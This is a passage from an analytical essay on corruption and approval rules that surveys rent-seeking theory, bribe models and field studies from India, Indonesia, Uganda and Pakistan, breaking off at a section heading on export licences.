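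The World Bank calls the six-point difference between the scores for rules and practice an "efficiency gap". The two scores measure different things on scales that the Bank chose, so the size of the gap is hard to interpret. A comparison among economies with young populations is more useful. Their practice scores average 49 where growth is slow and 56 where it is fast, though the Bank doesn't claim that one causes the other.

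These scores do not measure how often officials ask for bribes. The Enterprise Surveys are a better source, because firms themselves answer questions about delays and requests for payment. The surveys have now covered 164 economies in a single cycle, from 2023 to 2026. When the World Bank presented the results in October 2026, it highlighted findings on productivity, management and innovation, so the headline results do not update the evidence on bribery. A Business Ready edition covering 164 economies is due by the end of 2026.

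### Using a count

A high count is a reason to examine an approval rule more closely, because many people may be able to stop an applicant, and countries with many such approval points tend to have more corruption. But it doesn't show that anyone is taking bribes, or that removing a step would reduce bribery. A low count is even weaker evidence that there is little corruption, since Zimbabwe required no more procedures than the United Kingdom. A ministry can also halve its count by merging two forms without reducing the official's power to refuse.

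It would help to count only the steps where somebody can say no or fail to answer, and to record how long each applicant waits at each one. The spread among similar applicants deserves more attention than the average. If one restaurant gets its licence in three days and a similar one waits ninety, the reviewer should pull both files and find out why.

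## Estimating what an approval is worth and what people spend to get it

A count of procedures gives the same weight to a stamp nobody would pay for and a licence worth millions. To judge how much trouble an approval will cause, a drafter also needs to know what applicants would gain from it and how much they will spend trying to get it. Economists have estimated the gains with some success but have mostly had to guess at the spending.

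### Spending $99 to win $100

In the 1950s, economists began to measure what monopolies and tariffs cost a country. They counted the purchases people gave up because prices were too high, but not the extra money the remaining buyers paid, since the seller gained what those buyers lost. Their estimates were tiny. Arnold Harberger estimated that monopoly cost the United States 0.07% of national product in 1929, and said he was amazed by how low the figure was.

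Gordon Tullock thought these studies had missed a cost. *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept* (Tullock, 2003) revisits the argument he published in 1967. Suppose a firm can spend $99 to get rid of its competitors and earn an extra $100 as a result. It will do so, and its profit will rise by $1. An economist who looks only at profits will conclude that the monopoly hardly matters. But if the firm spent the $99 on lobbying, as a steel firm might to get limits on imports, that money is a loss to the economy. Tullock compared this to theft, which transfers goods but also uses up labour and steel in burglars' tools and householders' locks.

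Three journals rejected the paper, two on the grounds that it was wrong and one on the grounds that its argument was already well known. The economist Anne Krueger reached the same idea independently in 1974 and coined the term "rent-seeking". Richard Posner applied it to monopoly and regulation the following year.

### Import licences and the waste they invite

When a government limits imports, licence holders can buy at the world price and sell at the higher domestic price. Krueger's *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* describes three ways of handing out these licences, each of which encourages firms to waste resources in a different way.

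Some governments licensed materials in proportion to the size of each applicant's factory, a system that Jagdish Bhagwati and Padma Desai had studied in India. If two identical textile mills share a quota of dye, each gets half. If one mill doubles its plant, it gets two-thirds, so the other doubles too. Each then gets half again, and together they have twice the machinery but make no more cloth. This may be one reason critics of Indian licensing found so many factories partly idle.

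For consumer goods, officials often divided the quota among all the wholesalers who applied. This drew in new wholesalers until each was too small to be efficient and earned only an ordinary living. The waste was hard to see because nobody in the trade looked rich.

Under the third system, officials decided at their own discretion. Firms spent money on trips to the capital or moved their offices there. Some paid bribes, hired officials' relatives, or gave officials jobs when they retired.

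Krueger used a small model of an economy to argue that a quota costs more than a tariff that keeps out the same quantity of goods. Suppose 100 workers can handle all of a country's imports, and a farm worker earns $10 a day. A quota raises prices until the import trade takes in $3,000 a day, or $30 for each worker. People leave the farms to try for licences until 300 people share the $3,000 and the average income in the trade has fallen to $10. Imports have not increased, so 200 of those people add nothing, and the farms lose $2,000 of output a day.

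That $2,000 is also the rent, because the 100 workers who were needed would each have earned $20 more than on a farm. In symbols, if T is what the trade takes in, w the farm wage, N the number of workers needed and S the surplus, people stop arriving when w = T/(N + S), and therefore

rent = T − wN = wS.

(The example holds wages and prices fixed. If each extra person on the land adds less to the harvest than the one before, the rent somewhat overstates the output lost.)

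Under a tariff, importers would pay the $2,000 to the treasury and nobody would have a reason to leave the farms. Firms lobby for tariffs too, which was Tullock's own example, but Econlib's *Anne O. Krueger* gives a reason to expect less lobbying for tariffs than for licences. A tariff protects every producer in the industry, so each would rather let the others pay for the lobbying, while a licence belongs to the firm that wins it.

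Krueger accepts that, on this argument, a government could avoid the waste by giving every licence to one importer and refusing all other applications for good. The country would generally be richer than if many firms competed for the licences, but the government would be openly favouring one firm.

### How large the rents were

Krueger estimated the rents in India in 1964 item by item.

| Source of rent | Rs million | How she arrived at it |
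|---|---|---|
| Import licences | 10,271 | 75% of the value of imports |
| Controlled goods such as steel, cement and cars | 3,000 | The lower of two estimates in a 1966 book on corruption |
| Railways | 602 | Reported commissions on purchases and unofficial loading fees |
| Rationed bank loans | 407 | Banks lent at 6%; she assumed a free market would charge at least 8% |
| Public investment | 365 | An official inquiry's estimate that at least 5% was lost |
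| Total | 14,645 | 7.3% of national income |

Krueger calls these estimates crude. Import licences make up 70% of the total. Their estimated value is based on one sentence from the Santhanam Committee, the official inquiry into corruption, which said licences were worth 100% to 500% of their face value. Krueger used 75% to be cautious. The total would have been 9% of national income at 100%, and 36% at 500%.

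The items in Krueger's total also measure different things. She estimated what an import licence was worth to its holder, but for railways she added up the bribes and commissions that staff and buyers took. In *Corruption in India*, Sukhtankar and Vaishnav (2015) warn of a similar problem with press reports of later scandals, which mix bribes, embezzlement and public assets sold too cheaply. Krueger's figure also excludes the licences firms needed to build factories, the best-known part of the licence raj, because she had no sound basis for valuing them.

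Her estimate for Turkey in 1968 uses better data. A colleague had collected prices for goods making up about 10% of imports. The goods cost 547 million lira on arrival and 1,443 million after duties and charges, and wholesalers sold them for 3,568 million. Krueger allowed wholesalers a normal markup of 50% and attributed the remaining 1,404 million, about 2.6 times what the goods cost on arrival, to the licences. Since imports were 6% of national income, she put the rents at about 15% of gross national product (GNP).

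The method is sound because researchers can observe the gap between two prices, but the estimate depends on the assumed markup. If wholesalers had needed a 100% markup to cover storage, transport and risk, the same prices would give an estimate of about 7.5% of GNP. She also had to assume that the other 90% of imports were like the sample.

Mohammad and Whalley (1984), in *Rent Seeking in India*, estimated a much larger figure, 30–45% of GNP in 1980–81. They counted controls on capital, goods and labour markets as well as on foreign trade, so the difference doesn't show that rents had grown sixfold since 1964. They also assumed that people spend as much on seeking rents as the rents are worth. Taken literally, this means that people in India used up resources worth at least 30% of national output chasing permits and privileges, which is hard to believe of a country where most people worked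 on farms. The estimate makes more sense as an upper limit on the waste, if the rents were as large as they thought.

Krueger was more careful about this step. She said her figures measure waste only if people compete for the rents, and that it is difficult, perhaps impossible, to observe how hard they compete.

### How much rivals spend

Tullock later proposed a simple contest that gives an answer in theory. Several rivals want a prize worth V. Each spends some money, which nobody gets back, and each one's chance of winning equals his share of the total spending, as in a raffle. If one rival spends x and the others together spend y, his expected gain is

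V · x/(x + y) − x.

He keeps adding money until another dollar raises the value of his chances by exactly a dollar, which happens when V · y/(x + y)² = 1. With n identical rivals, y is (n − 1)x, so

each spends V(n − 1)/n², and together they spend V(n − 1)/n.

If four rivals compete for a prize of 100, each spends 18.75 and the total is 75. Each has a one-in-four chance of winning, worth 25, so his expected gain is 6.25. If one rival alone raised his spending to 28.75, his chance would rise to about 34%, but his expected gain would fall to about 5. Two rivals would spend 50 in total, and ten would spend 90. As the number of rivals grows, total spending approaches the whole prize, so the assumption that cost equals rent describes a contest with very many rivals.

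Total spending depends even more on how much money influences the decision. Suppose each rival's chance of winning is proportional to his spending raised to a power r, where r is between 0 and 1. Total spending is then rV(n − 1)/n. If r is one half, the four rivals spend 37.5 instead of 75. If the official draws names from a hat, r is zero and nobody has a reason to spend. If r is well above 1, so that the biggest spender nearly always wins, the total can come close to the full prize even with two rivals.

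The formula also assumes that the prize is worth the same to everyone. If a licence is worth 100 to one firm and 20 to its only rival, they spend about 14 and 3 respectively. The weaker firm has little reason to compete, so the stronger one doesn't need to spend much to stay ahead. Low spending may therefore mean that one applicant is so far ahead that the others have given up. Rivals who dislike risk also usually spend less. The model leaves out anyone who might join the contest later.

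### Why bribes are often small

Bribes are often worth far less than the favors they buy, a gap economists call the Tullock paradox. Bardhan (1997), in *Corruption and Development*, calls the gap astonishing and repeats one of Tullock's examples. The New York congressman Mario Biaggi used his influence with the federal government to save a huge Brooklyn dockyard from bankruptcy, and received three Florida holidays worth $3,000.

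Part of the explanation is that few people can compete. An outsider may not know whom to pay, and someone who does know risks going to prison or paying an official who then does nothing. Econlib's point about tariffs also applies here, since firms that would all benefit from a favour each leave the others to pay for it.

Bardhan also describes a model by Eric Rasmusen and Mark Ramseyer in which politicians sell favours for less than they lose by granting them. Five legislators vote on a law that would help one lobbyist and anger the public. If it passes, each loses 10, however he voted. If only one legislator votes for it, it fails and he loses 5. A legislator who expects the others to vote yes will lose 10 anyway, so he may as well vote yes for a trivial bribe. If all five reason this way, the lobbyist gets the law for almost nothing. A dictator who would bear the whole loss of 50 would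 demand at least 50. The model fits stories of small bribes in democracies and of billions paid to rulers such as Mobutu in Zaire. However, party discipline can let legislators bargain together, and Bardhan mentions reports that Japan's ruling party raised billions of dollars in that way.

These explanations are plausible, but the evidence for them is mostly anecdotes about people who got caught. A bribe is also only part of what an applicant spends. A firm that gives a congressman a $3,000 holiday may have paid its lawyers and lobbyists a hundred times as much, and that spending would not appear in the criminal case.

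Small bribes can buy decisions that do great harm. *Rent-Seeking as Process* (Khan, 2000) argues that economists have paid too much attention to what people spend on rent-seeking and too little to what the spending buys. Khan compared South Korea, Malaysia, Thailand and the Indian subcontinent and concluded that spending on rent-seeking differed fairly little between them, while the rents differed far more. A subsidy, for example, can help a firm learn to make ships that sell abroad, or it can keep an incompetent firm alive for decades. Rent-seeking can even do some good, as in a 1982 model by Bhagwati in which people spend money to get rid of a harmful restriction.

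### When a bribe is also waste

A bribe, unlike a trip to the capital, mostly moves money from one person to another. In a 2024 interview quoted by Econlib, Krueger recalled being taught in graduate school that corruption therefore didn't matter much. Khan similarly points out that the standard model measures what people spend on rent-seeking, which can be much more than the cost to society.

Krueger argued that people will compete for the jobs in which officials collect bribes. If a customs post brings in ten times its salary, many people will want it. They may spend years on degrees only to qualify, or stay unemployed while they wait for a vacancy. Most will fail to get the post, and their time is lost. This can happen even if many officials are honest, as long as the hope of bribes attracts extra candidates. Bardhan cites work by Arye Hillman and Eliakim Katz that extends the argument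 up the hierarchy. If a junior customs officer must hand part of his takings to his superior, people will compete for the superior's job as well.

In parts of India, officials paid for such jobs. Wade (1982), in *The system of administrative and political corruption*, describes how irrigation engineers in a South Indian state collected money from farmers who wanted water and from contractors who wanted work. The engineers passed part of it to senior officers and politicians, who decided where each engineer would serve. An engineer who paid too little, or refused favours to a politician's supporters, could be transferred. The politicians needed the money for elections. People in the area told Wade that nobody should stand for the state assembly without at least 100,000 rupees to hand.

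The price of a post shows roughly what its approvals are worth in bribes. The engineers who paid 1.5 million rupees for a two-year posting must have expected to collect at least 750,000 a year, about twenty times their salary. A drafter can rarely find better evidence, because people buying a post have a strong incentive to estimate the bribes carefully. An engineer who has paid for his post has to take bribes to recover his money, so replacing a corrupt engineer with a new one may not reduce bribery.

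Most of that 1.5 million was another transfer rather than waste. The greater loss was probably in farm output, since Wade thought the trade in posts was an important reason why canal irrigation performed badly. He cites a study of the Kosi canals in Bihar, in northern India, where contractors normally gave about 40% of each bill to officials and kept 10–20% as profit, leaving roughly half the money for the canals.

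Wade suspected that other departments worked the same way. More than thirty years later, Sukhtankar and Vaishnav still listed flawed recruitment and postings among the four main causes of corruption in India.

### A rough method for a drafter

Someone drafting an approval rule can make a useful estimate from the value of the approval, the cost of each day's delay and the number of rivals.

An approval is worth what the applicant would earn with it, minus the most he could earn without it. A drafter should estimate this separately for applicants who qualify and those who don't. If a restaurant meets the fire code, the most an inspector can extort is its whole profit, which it would lose if he refused approval. A restaurant that would need $30,000 of new ventilation to pass will pay a bribe of up to about $30,000 to avoid installing it. If approvals are limited in number and can be resold,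 the resale price is a good guide to their value. If they can't be resold, the drafter can compare the prices of the restricted goods with and without the restriction, as Krueger did for Turkey.

An approver who must eventually say yes can still demand money for not delaying. For the coffee chain's $50,000 advertising order, the finance manager's consent is worth $10,000 to the advertising firm. Suppose each day of waiting costs the firm $300 in idle staff, and she can hold the order for twenty days before anyone asks about it. She could then demand up to $6,000 to approve it immediately, without threatening to refuse.

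The number of rivals matters if one applicant's approval shuts out another. Suppose three other advertising firms with the same costs are after the order, and the manager's decision settles which of the four gets it. The raffle formula then predicts that the four firms will spend $7,500 in total, on lunches and sales visits if not on bribes. If her decision affects only the one firm, there is no contest and the drafter can ignore the number of rivals. The raffle formula is only a starting point, and it is worth halving and doubling the assumed influence of money to see how much the answer changes.

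These figures are for one order. If the manager approves 200 like it each year, she decides who gets $2 million in rents, and the chain should set its checks on her with that sum in mind.

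## Choosing how many approvers there are and whether they coordinate

The advertising firm had only the finance manager to satisfy. If the coffee chain also required the legal department and the head of marketing to agree, three people could stop the order and each could ask for money. If instead any one of three finance managers could approve it, the firm could go to another when one asked for a bribe, so the bribes would be very different even with the same number of approvers.

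Shleifer and Vishny explain why by treating a corrupt official as a shopkeeper who sells permits at whatever price brings in the most money. The price he can charge depends on who else is selling and whether the sellers coordinate.

### Permits as goods for sale

Suppose a permit has an official fee of $20, and 100 − P applicants will go ahead if they must pay P dollars in all. An honest official charges $20, and 80 people get permits. A corrupt official may still have to pass the fee on to the treasury, which Shleifer and Vishny call corruption without theft. He then keeps only what he collects above $20, so he earns the most by charging $60, and 40 people get permits.

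Under corruption with theft, the official hides the sale and keeps the fee as well. Permits now cost him nothing, so he does best by charging $50. Ten more people get permits than without theft, but the treasury receives nothing.

With an official fee of $70, he would charge $85 if he passed the fee on to the government, but still only $50 if he kept it. Applicants would then pay him $20 less than they would pay an honest clerk, so they would have no reason to report him. An importer who gives a customs officer half the duty he owes has no reason to report the officer either, and his competitors may have to do the same to compete. A ministry can make this kind of theft harder by regularly matching the permits it has issued against the fees it has received.

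### One seller or several

The effect of the number of approvers is easiest to see when there is no official fee. A single official who charges P collects P(100 − P), which is largest when P is $50. At that price, 50 applicants proceed and he makes $2,500.

Now suppose a builder needs both a building permit and a fire certificate, from two officials who don't coordinate. These are complementary approvals, since either official can block the project. If they charge p₁ and p₂, the first official collects

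p₁(100 − p₁ − p₂),

and does best when 100 − 2p₁ − p₂ = 0. The second official faces the same problem, so each charges $33.3. The builder pays $66.7 and only 33.3 projects in a hundred go ahead. With n officials, each charges 100/(n + 1) and the total is 100n/(n + 1).

| Independent officials | Each charges ($) | Applicant pays ($) | Applicants who proceed | Officials' combined takings ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
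| 1 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 2,500 |
| 2 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 2,222 |
| 5 | 16.7 | 83.3 | 16.7 | 1,389 |
| 10 | 9.1 | 90.9 | 9.1 | 826 |

Officials who set their prices independently hurt applicants and also earn less than officials who coordinate, because each ignores how his price affects the others' sales. Suppose two officials each charge $25, so that 50 builders proceed and each official makes $1,250. If one raises his price to $26, one builder drops out and he makes 26 × 49 = $1,274, which is $24 more, but his colleague loses $25. The colleague has the same incentive, so both keep raising prices until each charges about $33.33 and makes about $1,111.

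This also gives other agencies a reason to invent permits. An agency earns something from each permit it adds, even though the addition reduces what all the officials collect in total. As the number of permits grows, their total price approaches $100, at which nobody builds anything.

The problem is much older than modern government. *Tolling the Rhine in 1254* (Gardner, Gaston and Masson, 2002) treats the river's medieval toll stations as complementary monopolies. A truck crossing Togo on the coastal road travels only 52 kilometres, but in 2017–2020 it met between 7 and 13 checkpoints, with bribes of $132 to $418, according to the French research centre CEPII. The authorities had set up far more checkpoints along such routes than the regulations provided for.

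Bribes should be much lower if the applicant needs approval from only one of several officials. If one passport clerk asks for $10, the clerk at the next window can win the customer by asking for $9. Unless the clerks collude, this competition pushes the bribe towards zero. If they can steal the official fee, it also pushes the price the applicant pays below that fee, at the treasury's expense.

The price falls more slowly if officials compete by choosing how many permits to sell and let the price adjust. In the same example, two officials would sell a total of 66.7 permits at $33.3 each, and n officials would sell a total of 100n/(n + 1) at 100/(n + 1) each. These are the formulas for complementary approvals with price and quantity swapped.

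### Bribes on the road to Aceh

Olken and Barron (2009), in *The Simple Economics of Extortion*, tested this theory by sending local surveyors along with truck drivers to and from Aceh, a province in northern Sumatra, Indonesia. Researchers rarely get to observe enough bribes for such a test, but between November 2005 and July 2006 the surveyors joined 304 trips and recorded more than 6,000 illegal payments to police, soldiers and weigh-station staff. The payments averaged about $40 a trip, or 13% of the trip's cost, which was more than the driver and his assistant earned.

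At a typical checkpoint, the driver handed over $0.55 to $1.10, or a packet or two of cigarettes, and drove on. If he refused, the officer might beat him, delay him or write a ticket that would make him miss several days of work. Officers mentioned a specific violation in only 21 of 5,387 payments, so nearly all of these payments were extortion. Weigh stations also took collusive bribes. Most trucks were well over the legal weight, and 97% of those escaped a ticket because their drivers paid. But two-thirds of the trucks within the limit also paid something.

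In August 2005, the Indonesian government and separatist rebels signed a peace agreement that ended a 30-year civil war, and 31,690 of the 55,480 soldiers and police in Aceh left over the following months. On the road from Meulaboh to Medan, the number of checkpoints inside Aceh fell from about 31 to between 2 and 3 during the study. The road continues through the province of North Sumatra, where no troops left and the number stayed at about 12. If officials set bribes the way shopkeepers set prices, those at the North Sumatra checkpoints should have raised theirs once fewer officials in Aceh were taking a share.

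Olken and Barron estimated that the average bribe in North Sumatra rose by about 0.54% to 0.81% for each 1% fall in the number of checkpoints on the whole route, an elasticity of between −0.54 and −0.81.

What drivers pay in total is the number of checkpoints, n, times the average bribe. If the average bribe is proportional to n^ε, where ε is the elasticity, then

total payments are proportional to n^(1 + ε).

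Drivers reported about 90 stops along the two main routes before the withdrawal, and surveyors later counted about 18, a fall of 80%. With an elasticity of −0.55, each remaining checkpoint would charge about 2.4 times as much as before, and total payments would fall by only 51%. With −0.81, each would charge about 3.7 times as much and the total would fall by just 26%. (The figure of 90 comes from interviews, and drivers often can't remember how many checkpoints they passed.)

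An elasticity of −1 would mean that removing checkpoints saved drivers no money. This would happen if one commander set the price for the whole road, because he would want the same total however many officers collected it. Most of Olken and Barron's estimates are too imprecise to rule out an elasticity of −1.

Comparing districts within Aceh gave better evidence that checkpoints set their prices independently. The price of crossing a district fell by about 0.6% to 0.7% for each 1% fall in the number of checkpoints. If the district commander had fixed that price, it would have stayed the same when some of his checkpoints closed.

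The linear example above fits these results poorly. With dozens of independent checkpoints, its elasticity would be very close to −1, and total bribes would nearly reach the level at which no truck would travel. The officers actually took less than a dollar each on average. Olken and Barron say it remains a puzzle why armed officers had so little bargaining power. Their study is therefore good evidence that bribes respond to the number of people taking them, but weaker evidence for any exact formula.

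An officer's place along the road also affected the size of the bribe. Suppose a load is worth $100 on arrival and each officer can extract a fifth of whatever the driver still stands to gain. The last officer gets $20. The one before him gets a fifth of the remaining $80, or $16, because the driver expects to pay the last officer $20. This is a form of hold-up, since a driver near Medan has already used his fuel and paid the earlier officers. On the Meulaboh road, bribes rose by about 16% from the start of a trip to the end. Trucks travelled in both directions, so the researchers could compare what the same checkpoint charged early and late in a trip. The other route, from Banda Aceh, showed no clear pattern. It passes through several cities, and officers may not have known how far a truck was going.

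Officers also charged drivers more if their cargo was valuable and less if their truck was older than about 12 years, which few were. Payments were about 17% higher if an officer had a visible gun, and about 5% higher for each additional officer at the checkpoint.

At the Gebang weigh station, drivers could buy a dated coupon from a criminal organisation in Medan for about $16 and then pay the staff a flat bribe of $5.50, however overloaded their trucks were. Without a coupon, the bribe rose with the weight. The coupon therefore saved the most money for drivers of the most overloaded trucks, even though engineers estimate that road damage rises with the fourth power of a truck's weight.

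The 304 trips were not a random sample. Olken and Barron depended on firms willing to take a surveyor, and they left out empty trucks, tsunami aid convoys and the special trucks that carry timber. Drivers knew someone was watching, although the officers apparently did not. The surveyor's presence probably didn't distort the payments much, because drivers received a fixed sum for expenses and kept whatever was left, so they always wanted to pay as little as possible. Asking drivers would have been less accurate, because those interviewed at about the same time reported more than twice what the surveyors saw.

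A greater concern is that recovery from the 2004 tsunami may have raised what shippers on the Meulaboh road were willing to pay just as the checkpoints disappeared. The researchers couldn't rule this out. Comparing districts avoids the problem, but it shows only how bribes shifted along the road, not how their overall level changed.

### A single desk

If separate officials charge too much, a government can let one office decide everything. In the linear example, replacing five independent departments with one office cuts the applicant's total payment from $83.3 to $50 and triples the number who proceed. But a one-stop permit office does this only if its staff can grant the permit themselves. If they send the file on to the same five departments, the applicant makes fewer trips, but each department can still hold up the permit.

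Corrupt officials sometimes centralise bribe collection themselves. In a pilot survey on the road between Jakarta and Bandung, Olken and Barron found that truckers mostly made monthly payments to police and associated criminal organisations, and paid little at checkpoints. Officials there may have learned to coordinate so that their combined bribes wouldn't make the route too expensive for truckers to use.

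Shleifer and Vishny give the Philippines under Ferdinand Marcos as an example on a national scale. A firm paid at the top, and officials lower down did not ask for another bribe. Suharto, who ruled Indonesia until 1998, ran a similar system. McLeod (2008), in *The Soeharto Era*, calls it a franchise that used the government's power to benefit the president, his family, his business cronies and key officials. Another work by McLeod (2008) describes how the regime gave the exclusive right to import cloves, an essential ingredient of Indonesian cigarettes, to two firms, one owned by the president's half-brother and the other by a close crony. Other favoured people, often serving or retired military officers, received sole logging rights over large areas of rainforest. The holders shared their profits with Suharto's family and senior members of the franchise.

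Indonesia grew quickly under this system. Inside Indonesia's *Corruption Inc* offers one explanation, Shleifer and Vishny's theory that centralised bribery damages growth less than decentralised bribery. McLeod's *After Soeharto* describes a country that had "gained democracy but lost effective government" and was struggling to sustain growth of even 3–4%. This slow growth after Suharto also seems to fit the theory, but it is weak evidence because Indonesia was still recovering from the Asian financial crisis.

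Comparing total bribes also makes the single desk look better than it is. In the model, the official sells to anyone who pays $50, but Suharto sold or gave away the right to exclude competitors. Smokers probably paid for the clove monopoly through higher cigarette prices, which would not appear in any count of bribes.

A ruler who collects everything also has more reason to protect the system. In the example he makes $2,500, while ten independent officials make about $83 each. Unlike a fire inspector, he also controls the police who might investigate him.

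Removing only the person at the top can make things worse for applicants. Olken and Barron warn that total bribes could rise if the same officials stay in place but stop coordinating. A reformer who breaks up a central system should therefore also reduce the number of officials who can stop an applicant.

### Letting applicants choose

Competition between approvers seems to reduce extortion. In *Bargain to Extort*, Foltz and Li studied two alternative truck routes in West Africa. When roadworks made one less attractive, officials on the other demanded larger bribes and delayed trucks for longer, because drivers had less reason to avoid that route.

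*Corruption and competition among bureaucrats* (Ryvkin and Serra, 2020) reports a laboratory experiment in which some participants played officials who could demand bribes for a service such as issuing a licence. Demands fell significantly when officials had to compete. Letting the officials talk before setting their demands weakened the effect, but they couldn't sustain collusion for long.

Adding approvers does not always reduce bribery, however. *Is More Competition Always Better* (Ryvkin and Serra, 2019) reports a separate experiment in which increasing the number of officials had no effect on bribes when looking for another official cost a lot, and raised them when it cost little. The result did not appear when Ryvkin and Serra presented the same game as an ordinary market, which they attribute to differences in how people searched. These are games with small stakes, but they suggest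 that a ministry with two competing offices should make it easier to switch between them before it opens a third.

The main objection to competing approvers is that unqualified applicants can seek out the laxest one, and competition lowers the bribe they have to pay that approver.

Deforestation in Indonesia increased as more districts gained the power to approve logging. After Suharto fell, the government gave districts much more power, and the number of districts on the main forest islands rose from 189 in 2000 to 312 in 2008. A logging company generally needed the consent of only the district where it cut the trees, and officials could sell it permits beyond the legal quota. Burgess, Hansen and colleagues (2012), in *The Political Economy of Deforestation in the Tropics*, used satellite images to compare deforestation across provinces whose districts split at different times. Each additional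 district in a province raised deforestation there by about 8.2% and lowered local wood prices by 3.3%.

Burgess and colleagues doubt that poor law enforcement by new districts explains the effect, because the effect grew over time and was no stronger in the newly created part of a divided district. They also found it in zones where all logging was illegal, so changes in official quotas can't be the whole explanation. The fall in prices fits competition between districts selling permits. The researchers note that more districts could have meant higher bribes and less logging if loggers had needed every district along the route to agree, which is the arrangement that hurt truckers in Aceh.

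Defenders of competition can reply that it lowers a bribe only to the point where the official no longer gains by accepting it. The bribe can fall to zero for a qualified applicant, because approving one carries no risk, but the official could lose his job for approving an unqualified one. If discovery would cost him $40,000 and there is a 10% chance of it, Aidt's condition implies that he needs a bribe of at least about $4,400, however many rivals he has. Some applicants won't find an undeserved approval worth that much. But this deterrent works only if somebody checks approvals afterwards. Without checks, the minimum bribe for approving an unsafe building is also close to zero.

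A shared record of applications would help as well. If an office can see that two others have refused the same plans, it has a reason to look closely, and an auditor can start with the cases where an approval followed a refusal. If applicants can ask for another approver but cannot choose which one, they can escape an extortionist without being able to pick the laxest office.

Extortion is the greater danger for passports and other approvals that nearly everyone is entitled to, so several offices should be able to issue them. Requiring two independent consents makes more sense for a dynamite factory, because an unqualified owner would then have to corrupt both officials. But both officials could also demand money from an honest owner, so the ministry should reserve the second consent for projects that could seriously harm other people.

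## Choosing when approval is given: before or after the money is spent

The owner of a dynamite factory is in a much weaker position if he has to ask for approval after he has built it. He can't move the blast walls to another town, and hardly anyone else has a use for them. An official who wanted $10,000 for his consent before construction might get a share of the whole factory after construction. Economists developed the theory of hold-up for contracts between private firms, but it applies to officials like this one with little change.

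### The price of asking late

*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) gives the example of a printing press that its owner installed for one publisher. The publisher pays $5,500 a day. The press costs $1,500 a day to run, and the owner needs another $4,000 a day to recover what he paid for it. But he has already paid for it, and the next-best publisher would offer only $3,500 a day. The first publisher can therefore cut his payment almost to $3,500, and the owner will keep printing at a loss of nearly $2,000 a day.

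Oliver Williamson argued that many suppliers may compete for an order before the contract is signed, but once the buyer and the chosen supplier have invested in dealing with each other, neither can easily leave. Paul Grout showed in 1984 that this problem reduces investment. If a firm and a trade union can't make a binding wage agreement, the union can claim part of the return on machines the firm has already bought, so the firm buys fewer machines.

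An approver can block a project, which gives him the same kind of leverage as a publisher or a workforce, even though he contributes nothing to it. Suppose a project costs 60 and is worth 100 if an official approves it, and that he and the investor split any gain equally. If they bargain before the investor has spent anything, the gain is 40, so each takes 20 and the project goes ahead. If they bargain afterwards, the 60 is already spent, so they split the full 100. The official takes 50, and the investor gets 50 after spending 60. An investor who foresees this loss of 10 won't build.

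If V is the project's value, C its cost and s the official's share, an investor who must bargain afterwards builds only if

(1 − s)V > C.

If the official and the investor split a project's value equally, the investor will build a project that costs 60 only if it is worth more than 120. Projects worth between 60 and 120 would be worth more than they cost, but nobody builds them, so the official gets nothing from them either. He would do better to promise in advance to take only 20, but the investor has no reason to believe him, since no court will enforce the promise. Paying him early doesn't solve the problem if he gets another chance to refuse.

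The loss depends on how much of the investment the investor could recover. If he could sell the equipment for R after a refusal, he ends up with

R + (1 − s)(V − R) − C.

He breaks even if R is 20 and makes 10 if R is 40. The owner of a food truck can drive to another town if an inspector asks for too much, but someone who has fitted out a restaurant can't move it.

Delay makes things worse for the investor if the finished project loses value while it stands idle. Suppose it loses 1 a day. An investor who holds out for ten days and then pays half of what is left keeps 45 instead of 50. The official also gets 5 less, but he has other applicants, and a reputation for patience helps him with all of them. If the official can't refuse and has to decide within 20 days, his threat is much weaker, because the most he can make the investor lose is 20. Splitting that 20 equally in return for immediate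 approval gives the official 10 and leaves the investor a profit of 30. An honest official who takes 50 days to approve the project does the investor as much damage as a corrupt one who takes a bribe of 50, since the investor loses 10 either way.

The equal split is only an assumption. Armed officers in Aceh took far less than an equal share from each truck, although their bribes rose towards the end of one route.

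### Which firms pay in Uganda

If this theory is right, officials should demand more from firms that have more to lose and less from firms that could take their money elsewhere. *Who Must Pay Bribes and How Much?* (Svensson 2003) tested this with a survey of Ugandan firms that asked about bribes and collected detailed financial information. Some firms said they did not need to pay, and firms facing similar rules reported very different bribes.

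Whether a firm paid a bribe depended on how much it had to deal with officials, which varied with the regulations in its industry. Among the firms that paid, profitable ones paid more. Firms whose capital could earn a good return in some other use paid less, because they had what Svensson calls "refusal power". A trader whose main asset is a lorry would have much more of it than a baker with ovens built into the wall.

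Officials seem to base bribes on how much they estimate each firm can pay, because these results don't fit a fixed bribe for each licence or customs form. Svensson also suggests that officials set the prices of some public services partly so they can extract bribes.

Only about half of the surveyed firms gave answers that Svensson could use to analyze bribe amounts, and the others may have paid more or less. Firms might also have been profitable because bribes won them good contracts. That would explain the link between profits and bribes, but not why firms that could easily leave paid less, so the second result is better evidence for hold-up.

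### Moving authority to the buyers in Punjab

In Punjab, Pakistan, procurement officers buy supplies such as paper and printer toner for government offices. The Accountant General's office then checks the paperwork before the government pays. If its staff delay the paperwork, a shopkeeper who has already delivered toner has to wait for his money.

In *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*, Bandiera, Best and colleagues (2020) worked with the provincial government on an experiment with 600 procurement officers in 26 districts. They gave some officers more authority to buy without the monitors' approval, offered some a bonus for good performance, gave some both, and left the rest as they were. They compared prices for similar goods, so they could tell whether officers got better deals or just bought cheaper things.

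Giving officers more authority but no bonus cut prices by 9% without reducing quality. The effect was larger where the monitor tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year, and officers with more authority there also spent more time on procurement. Bonuses did little overall and worked only where the monitor did not cause delays, because officers have little reason to look for lower prices if someone else will hold up the purchase anyway.

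The experiment did not measure bribes. A monitor who approves everything in the last month may be extorting suppliers, protecting himself or working badly, and in all three cases suppliers who expect to wait for payment have a reason to charge more. But the result is evidence against adding a check, the usual response to corruption. VoxDev's *Autonomy* argues that checks before payment probably do more harm than good in many places, and recommends giving officers more freedom and auditing their purchases rigorously afterwards.

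That advice suits purchases such as toner, because an auditor can discover a year later that an officer overpaid, and the government can then recover the money or dismiss him. It would suit explosives badly, because a later audit can't undo the harm they cause. The officers in the experiment had also taken their jobs under the old rules, and VoxDev warns that greater freedom might attract dishonest applicants.

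### Nvidia's licences for China

A government can also ask for money in return for an approval. If the money goes to the treasury, no official has taken a bribe, but the timing of the demand still affects how much the applicant will pay.

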